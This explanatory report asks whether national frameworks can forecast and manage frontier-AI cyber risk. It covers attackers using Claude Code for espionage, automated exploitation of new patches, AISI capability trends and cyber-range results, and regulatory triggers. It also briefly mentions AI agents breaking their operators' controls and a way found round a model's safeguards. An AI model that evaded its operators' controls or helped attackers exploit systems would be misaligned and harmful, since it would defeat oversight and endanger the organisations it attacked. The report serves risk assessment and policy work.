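# Can a national framework predict and manage the cyber risks of frontier AI?

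## What does it mean for a country to predict and manage AI cyber risk?

AI cyber risk is the danger that AI will make attacks on computer systems more frequent, more successful or more damaging. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Few companies can build them, and most of the leading developers are American. A national framework is whatever a government uses to learn what these models can do and to limit the harm, such as statutes, executive orders, testing bodies and voluntary agreements with developers. The core of the United States framework is Executive Order 14409, which dates from June 2026.

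In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the larger moves, at perhaps four to six points per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. The group got into a small number of the organisations. The model reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results by hand.

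These figures come from Anthropic's own account of how its product was misused, and the company could see only what passed through Claude. The attackers used mostly ordinary open-source tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites independent analysts who saw the orchestration and volume as the new elements. Those are still serious changes, because a shortage of skilled people had been the main limit on how many such operations anyone could run. In a later review, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, though people still picked the targets and reviewed the output.

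### The models and the attacks

Developers train a frontier model on very large amounts of data rather than programming its abilities one by one, and it learns patterns that are useful for many tasks. A model that can write and understand software can also, to some degree, find flaws in it, so there is no separate hacking component for a developer to leave out. A model's abilities can keep improving after the initial training ends. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The same model can do more when somebody runs it as an agent, in a loop where it uses software tools, looks at the result and takes the next step.

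An ordinary cyberattack has four stages. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how it is set up, and then gets in using an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. The attacker next moves from the first machine through the network towards something valuable, usually with stolen passwords, and finally takes the data or does damage. Some attackers use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, but most don't need one. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

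All the stages have to succeed, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chance of a successful attack as a product, where each factor is the chance of getting through one stage given success in the stages before it:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose a model gets through each stage of an attack 70 per cent of the time. It then completes the whole attack in 24 per cent of attempts. If its success rate at each stage rises to 90 per cent, it completes 66 per cent. Because a moderate gain at every stage nearly triples the overall success rate, a model line can look unimpressive for a while and then become dangerous within a generation or two. Defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one stage. Entry is the hardest to block, because there are usually several ways in and the attacker needs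 only one.

### One skill, two uses

Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether a company wants to patch it or an intruder wants to exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built to look for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database in July 2025. Until then only attackers had known of the flaw, and it was fixed before they could use it. They also cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Whether such discoveries help or harm security depends on who knows about the flaws and how quickly they are fixed.

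Closing security flaws is the slow part, because a patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it. The patch also gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google described an operation by Russian-speaking hackers that had automated the use of such hints. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system monitored popular software for new patches, identified what they fixed, and drafted and launched attacks with no person involved. Google's analysts believe it was the first operation of its kind. An organisation that used to have weeks to install a patch may now have much less time.

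OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the answer to differ by organisation, with a large bank that has a good security team perhaps gaining an advantage while a small hospital on old software falls further behind. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, and it means that a government that restricts a model also takes something away from defenders. Governments can influence who gets the capability first and how much repair work gets done in the meantime.

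### Three forecasts

For a country, predicting AI cyber risk can mean forecasting what the next models will be able to do, when a model will cross a chosen threshold, or how much harm will follow. These forecasts get harder in that order. Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires a capability forecast, a fixed threshold, and an agreed way of measuring capability. Estimating harm requires assumptions about how attackers and defenders will behave.

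Capability is the easiest part to predict, because there are trends to extend. In late 2025 Anthropic said that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in evaluations. But new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and performance on tests before release is a poor guide to performance in real use, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Even careful judgements can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, according to TechInformed, the report concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. In July, British and American government testers published results for a simulated attack on a company network that involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The testers had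 switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was weakly defended. Even so, a minister who had planned the year around the February judgement would have planned badly. Collecting evidence takes time, and the report drew on evidence published before December 2025. It calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", because early measures may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may allow harm to occur first.

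Predicting when a model will cross a threshold adds two difficulties. First, a modest error in the estimated rate of progress can move the predicted date by half a year. If ability must grow eightfold to reach the threshold, it will take eighteen months if ability doubles every six months, but twelve if it doubles every four. Second, there is no agreed threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared the written policies of three leading developers. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automate an attack from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contained no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and a forecaster would have to give a separate date for each.

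Harm is harder again. Anterola and colleagues estimate it for each type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average damage when it does. Laboratory tests bear mainly on P. N depends on how many people decide to attack and what it costs them, and h on what they hit and how well the victim recovers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts the full calculation with nine detailed models of different attacks. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how a given test score would change each factor, and a computer simulation then combined the estimates with their uncertainties. The method makes assumptions visible, which is worth a good deal, but the step from test score to real attack remains a matter of judgement. Anterola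 and colleagues likewise describe their own parameter values as illustrative.

Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. The worldwide estimate they use is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If AI raised worldwide damage by a tenth, the extra $50 billion would be too small to detect given that interval. Counts of incidents are more certain but provide little information about causes. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. That figure covers only one month and doesn't separate the flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks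 using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. A forecast of AI's effect has to estimate how many of those four would have succeeded without it.

### Managing as a chain of tasks

A government can manage AI cyber risk well even if it forecasts poorly. It can still test every model as it arrives without knowing when one will cross a capability threshold. Even an excellent forecast will not protect a water company that never installs its patches. Managing the risk means measuring what a model can do, deciding whether that is too dangerous, restricting or releasing the model, monitoring how people use it, and fixing the weaknesses found.

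Developers measure the risk first because they have the model before anyone else. Specialist government bodies then test it too: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. CAISI now also appears in official documents as CAISSI, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Security agencies add secret knowledge of what foreign attackers can already do. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a model would make any difference to those attackers.

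Someone has to decide what test score indicates too much ability. So far developers have mostly set that limit themselves, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that do this. Legislatures can set it instead. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risks, roughly defined as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. In December 2026, federal safeguards were still a matter for the next Congress, judging by a Washington panel that Keith (2026) covered in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*.

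A developer can choose an option between full release and no release, such as opening a model to everyone with safeguards like refusals and account checks, or giving it only to trusted partners who use it to strengthen their defences. Anterola and colleagues treat the choice as a multiplier on expected harm, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a model published this way, known as an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it afterwards, so publication is the one release decision that a developer cannot reverse after discovering a problem.

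Monitoring falls to whoever can see the activity. A developer that runs its own model can see what customers ask the model to do, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But a developer cannot see how people use a rival's model or one running on their own machines. Police and security companies learn of misuse through its victims, often late. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the FBI warned of an AI attack tool that criminals had been using since at least August. Developers must also monitor the models themselves. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without anyone telling it to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover everything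 from preparation to recovery and reporting.

Repair falls largely to software companies and the operators of hospitals, power grids and banks, who have never trained a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, contains a sensible rule for dividing the work, which is that responsibility should go to those with control and the ability to remediate. That rule puts much of the burden on private operators, some of which lack both the staff and the money for it. Handoffs between parties are another weakness. The developer knows the model but not the hospital's network, and the hospital's technicians may not learn of a new capability until someone uses it to attack the hospital.

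### Room to act and notice in advance

Security agencies want the freedom to act on new information. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that widely available models capable of serious attacks were months rather than years away. A former intelligence official concluded in The Cipher Brief that a three-year defensive plan could be out of date before its first review. An agency that holds this view will not want to bind itself to a fixed list of conditions for acting. It may not want to publish the list either, since developers and adversaries would then know exactly how far they can go.

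Companies want to know the rules in advance. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer spends most of that before it has anything to sell. Its customers then build their own products on the model. OpenAI's proposals call for harmonised requirements that governments strengthen as capabilities evolve, but companies find it hard to plan for changes that come without warning. That happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department had published no criteria beforehand. According to reports they cite, it acted because someone had discovered a way round the models' safeguards. An official can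 fairly say that nobody could have predicted the date of that discovery, but a company can answer that a rule written in advance could still have set out what would happen when somebody made it.

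## Can a step change in AI cyber capability be predicted?

A step change is a rise in AI capability large and sudden enough to make existing rules or defences inadequate. The strongest candidate so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of how well it could break into software. It is a good test of forecasting because British government testers had estimated the pace of progress only weeks earlier and could compare the model with their estimate.

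### The doubling times

Those testers, who work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), track progress with a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. A model attempts a set of self-contained problems, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Each problem has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI uses the results to calculate the model's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

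In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The two figures sound fairly close, but over two years they lead to very different places:

2^(24/8) = 8

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the British government told companies in April that capabilities were doubling every four months. If that is the February figure rounded down, the rounding nearly doubles the projected two-year growth, from 34-fold to 64-fold.

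Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not replace its 4.7-month estimate with a shorter one. It wrote that it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. In late November 2026, AISI's list of blog posts still showed no newer estimate.

One reason for the silence may be that the tasks were too easy to measure the models' full ability. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. When a model passes every task, testers learn only that its ability exceeds what the hardest one requires.

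The February estimate had weaknesses even before that. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also had few models to fit a trend to. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. But over two years, that range of doubling times gives growth of between 28 and 58 times.

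A deeper problem is how much computing effort to allow. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Older models gained little from a larger budget because they got stuck early, but that has changed since November 2025. AISI, working with the testing firm Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A bigger budget therefore helps new models more than old ones, which makes the curve steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's conclusion that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget chosen. The same article notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks,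 so even a correct average hides much variation between tasks.

The doubling time therefore depends on the budget, so a useful forecast has to state the budget it is based on. The budget that matters is the amount attackers will be willing to spend.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four subnetworks and requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. By July 2026, the strongest models were completing it in most attempts. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

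Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. In May, AISI published results for a later saved version of the same model, called a checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before and that is built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecast based on model release dates would have missed this improvement, because both versions had the same name.

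An official account of frontier AI published only days before the Mythos announcement gave quite a different picture. On 30 March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, described eighteen months of AI progress in attacking a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the best public models had gone from completing almost none of the attack to completing more than half, at about £65 an attempt, but none had finished it.

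Their account doesn't name the network, but it was very probably The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, or half. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run by Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, which is £65 at about $1.31 to the pound. The two bodies were also working together on the subject, since AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a post they wrote jointly. If the range is the same, the NCSC's statement and the Mythos result, less than three weeks apart, were based on the same test. Mythos did not make the statement false, because it was not a public model, but the statement was no longer a good guide to what was coming.

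Ten attempts is a small sample, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's true completion rate is about 7 to 65 per cent if it finishes 3 of 10 attempts, and 26 to 88 per cent if it finishes 6. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. The rise in average steps and the completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress than the change from three to six.

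Later results from the same range confirm that this level was not reached by chance. In the joint British and American assessment of July 2026, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps (CAISI, 2026). With so few steps left, the range is no longer a good measure of how fast the leading models are improving.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

A completion rate is a poor measure of gradual improvement, because the chances of getting through each part of an attack multiply, and here there are 32 parts. If a model has the same chance p at every step, and the steps are independent of one another, then:

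P(finish) = p³²

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising a model's success rate at each step from 80 to 90 per cent halves the failure rate, but the model still fails to complete the attack about 97 times in 100. A later gain of about two percentage points, from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent, doubles the completion rate from 30 to 60 per cent. If successive models improved steadily, their completion rate would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise very quickly, which would look like a jump to anyone who counted only completed attacks.

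The formula is a simplification. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path, and a model that fails at one can usually try again until its budget runs out. Some steps are also much harder than others, and AISI's figures offer weak evidence of this. A model with a 96.3 per cent chance of success at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, whereas Mythos averaged 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent a step. At that rate it should have finished roughly two attempts in ten, but it finished none. With so few attempts, both gaps could be due to chance, but they fit a pattern in which most runs go smoothly for a while and then get stuck at one of a few hard steps.

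If that is how the attacks fail, a jump is harder to foresee than the table suggests. A model might complete 31 of the steps every time but always fail the remaining one, which would give it a completion rate of zero. If the next version got through the hard step three times in ten, the completion rate would jump to 30 per cent, and this could not have been predicted from the earlier rates. Similarly, on Cooling Tower the first version of Mythos got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure did not show what it could do to industrial equipment.

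Average progress through the attack gives more warning. By March 2026 the best models were getting about halfway, up from almost nowhere a year and a half earlier. That was a good reason to expect a model to finish before long, though not to predict that it would happen in April. A larger budget can also have a similar effect to a better model, because each retry raises the chance of getting past a hard step. AISI found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could complete attacks that the same model fails in the laboratory.

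### A trend or a break?

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony given to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, Meserole (2026) argued that the cyber capabilities of the newest models continued a long trend. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Without playing down the capabilities, he said that they "should not have come as a surprise", and that policymakers who were surprised needed better channels for learning what developers already knew.

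He offered two pieces of evidence. The first was a forecast researchers made in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models solve software engineering problems, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 per cent, and Mythos scored 93, so the forecast was roughly right. The second was a history of models finding zero-days. A model-based system found a flaw in the SQLite database during an American government competition in the summer of 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep had found about 20 by that August.

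This is good evidence that a model finding serious flaws in 2026 should not have astonished anyone, but weaker evidence that Mythos was on trend. SWE-bench tests ordinary software work, and because scores cannot exceed 100, improvements near the top look small. The rise from 80 to 93 means that failures fell from 20 in every 100 problems to 7. The zero-day counts come from different teams with different budgets and targets, so they do not form a trend that anyone could have extended to April 2026.

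Measures made for cyber work show a larger departure from trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index, and most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. The best scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Neither interval includes zero, so both models were ahead of the trend on this index, but the size of each lead is uncertain.

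People disagreed publicly about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5, partly because they relied on different versions of Mythos and different tests. Some who found it no better had used results from an early internal version of Mythos, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI found a clear gap between the models once it used the version that Anthropic's partners received and added newer, harder tests.

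The case for a break is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, so people were also looking much harder. The software library curl is a useful check because its maintainers had already examined it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that Mythos improved mainly at judging which flaws were real and how serious they were. Better judgement of this kind still saves experts a good deal of time.

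A comparison with ordinary software work suggests that the jump was partly specific to cyber. Using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos and 4.0 months with it. This is only mild evidence, because one added model can't move a fitted curve very far, but the SWE-bench scores also place Mythos fairly close to the general software trend. A government that assumed hacking ability would keep pace with general progress could have been surprised by the jump.

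Meserole is largely right about software engineering and the discovery of flaws, but his claim doesn't hold for exploit development. Even there, the trend gave some warning. Someone who extended Epoch AI's line in March 2026 would have expected a model as strong as Mythos around November, seven months after it arrived.

The consequences of a capability can also change abruptly when the capability itself does not. Epoch AI notes Anthropic's finding that earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while Mythos often could. With such an exploit, an attacker who could otherwise only crash a program can break into the organisation's systems. A hospital that installs patches every three months runs a tolerable risk while working exploits are scarce, but a dangerous one when they follow soon after each patch. Epoch AI expects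 that organisations would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. That would be a step change under the definition at the start of this section, even if every score had stayed on its trend line. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* also describes the advances brought by Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a step change, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing.

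The tests are a better guide than either description, because both suit the people who give them. An industry body that prefers to build on existing voluntary channels has reason to present progress as orderly, while a developer has reason to present its new model as a leap. Anthropic used that word for Mythos, although it is a member of the Forum.

Results from later models should show whether the trend itself has become faster. If Mythos was a single leap, progress should look slow for some months until the earlier trend catches up. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. That fits a single leap, but two months is too short a time to show much. Some newer tests can still measure further gains. On CyScenarioBench, whose tasks resemble those on cyber ranges, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview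 in 29.2 per cent, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

### How well have the experts done?

Forecasters can also survey people instead of extrapolating a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) infers that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

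The result deserves some caution because, as a reader pointed out beneath the article, the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. Still, the experts had allowed five years for a result that took weeks, and they had made the same kind of mistake before. The report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

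Other forecasters have done better. Respondents to a survey about 2025 were about right on AI test scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They already expected rapid progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Their success may reflect that outlook as much as forecasting skill, and the same outlook can prove wrong the following year. A government's choice of forecasters therefore partly determines the forecast it gets.

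The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a survey question about METR's software tasks that resembles AISI's measure of hacking ability. The median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 a model will complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success. Mythos had already completed all six of AISI's cyber tasks of that length. The two findings are compatible, because the sets of tasks differ and AISI's are self-contained puzzles. But anyone who used the survey's date to plan cyber defence would probably have been planning for a date years too late.

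Official forecasts of the threat have held up better where they avoided numbers. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would make existing kinds of attack more frequent and more damaging, without creating new ones. Campaigns so far mostly fit that description, since they relied on familiar weaknesses. The NCSC also expected that in the near term only highly capable states would harness the full potential of AI in advanced operations. This is harder to assess because, although Anthropic's later review of misuse found that lone criminals now run largely automated attacks, "full potential" is so vague that almost no evidence could disprove the forecast. Such vagueness also gives a government less to act on.

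### What a forecast can support

Suppose a legislature in autumn 2025 had wanted a new duty on developers to begin when models could handle eight-hour cyber tasks. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, so reaching eight hours required a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. The predicted date would have been December 2028 if the horizon doubled every eight months, or August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos completed all the long tasks in AISI's set by May 2026.

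The example is a little unfair because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time. But starting from a horizon twice as long removes only one doubling and moves the two dates earlier, to about April 2028 and March 2027, both still well after the event. A forecast made now could as easily err in the other direction. If a legislature took the leap to Mythos as the new normal pace, it might impose a duty long before any model warranted it, and developers would pay for safeguards against a danger that did not yet exist.

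It is more honest to forecast a range of dates. In autumn 2025 it would have been reasonable to say that models would probably first complete eight-hour tasks between 2027 and 2029, with some chance of doing so earlier. The chance of an earlier date would have been the valuable part of that forecast, because it gives a government reason to have its testers, legal powers and contacts with developers ready before the range begins. It also gives testers reason to build harder tests well before models pass the current ones, which AISI is now doing with cyber ranges that include active defenders.

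Forecasts can also justify precautions that are worth taking at any plausible speed. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that technology secretary Liz Kendall wrote to British business leaders on 15 April 2026, warning that the threats were changing and that their responses had to change too. The accompanying advice was conventional. Boards should take security seriously, and companies should adopt the government's basic certification scheme and sign up for the NCSC's guidance and early warnings. A company should do these things whether capability doubles every four months or every eight, so an error in the estimate does it little harm.

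The effect of a legal duty with a fixed starting date depends entirely on the forecast's timing, which has been its least reliable part. AISI cautions that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how test results will carry over to defended systems. Legislators can avoid setting a date by making the duty begin when a model passes a stated test, but the rule then depends on whether the test identifies dangerous models.

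## How can a government tell which models are dangerous?

A government cannot examine every AI model closely, so a rule needs a trigger, which is a criterion for which models or companies it covers. The usual candidates are the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, the model's measured ability, and evidence of how people use the model.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How quickly it dates |
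|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took the most computing power to train | Small but capable models, and gains from computing power at the time of use | Within months if training methods change |
| Size of developer | Everything a large developer does, including work on unreleased models | Capable models from small companies, and open-weight models that others alter | Slowly, as spending rises |
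| Measured capability | Any model that passes the test | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or never look for | With each generation of models |
| Observed use | Real misuse, whatever the model | The first serious attack, and activity that nobody sees | The rule lasts, but the evidence comes late |

### Computing power, companies and use

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to write into law. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure California's SB 1047 used in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats SB 1047 as a cautionary example because no research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Most of the bill's supporters saw the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

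OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed the bill. Much of the model's strength came from a later stage of training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A legislature also has to decide whether to count the computing power used in failed training runs that developers restart, or in using one model to produce training data for another. Companies would have reason to prefer whichever answer kept them just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

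A compute threshold still has a practical advantage, because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and know early whether they need to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests using compute as an initial filter. Testers would then compare each model above the threshold with a reference model to see whether its abilities are materially different.

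Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than individual models, such as any company whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. (Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.) They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, so the list would be short. The rule would also cover dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. The case for this grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI tightened its internal controls on GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks before releasing it, because a model that is good at hacking can do damage while still in the laboratory. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered that period.

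A company's size is a poor guide to which of its models are dangerous, though, and a trigger based on size misses a small firm that strengthens a published open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand the risks. On that view, the trigger determines which companies must let officials inspect them, and tests are needed to identify the dangerous models.

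Rules about use apply to what people do with AI, so they cover harm from any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that these rules put compliance costs on every business that adopts AI, and that developers lose customers as a result. For cyberattacks, the useful part of these rules is monitoring, because breaking into computers is already a crime and a new prohibition adds little. Confirmed misuse is the best evidence that a model is dangerous in practice, but a government gets it only after the harm, if at all.

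### How a capability test works

Measured capability comes closest to what a government wants to know. The United States chose it as the trigger in Executive Order 14409, with a threshold set through a classified process. Developers have used capability thresholds for longer and publish more about them. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied a coding model on 5 February 2026, describes the tests behind the first High label.

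Testing starts with defining a threat. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm in these ways and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. This is a sensible way to choose what to measure, but past attackers were people, and a model might cause harm in a way no human team would have.

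Testers then build tasks that require those skills. OpenAI used one test for each:

- Capture-the-flag puzzles at professional level, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real web applications, which the model has to find and exploit without seeing the source code.
- A cyber range with several scenarios.

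AISI's collection is larger, with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty as well as the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, yet Mythos completed the 32-step range slightly more often. The choice of tasks can therefore affect which model looks more dangerous, though both gaps are small.

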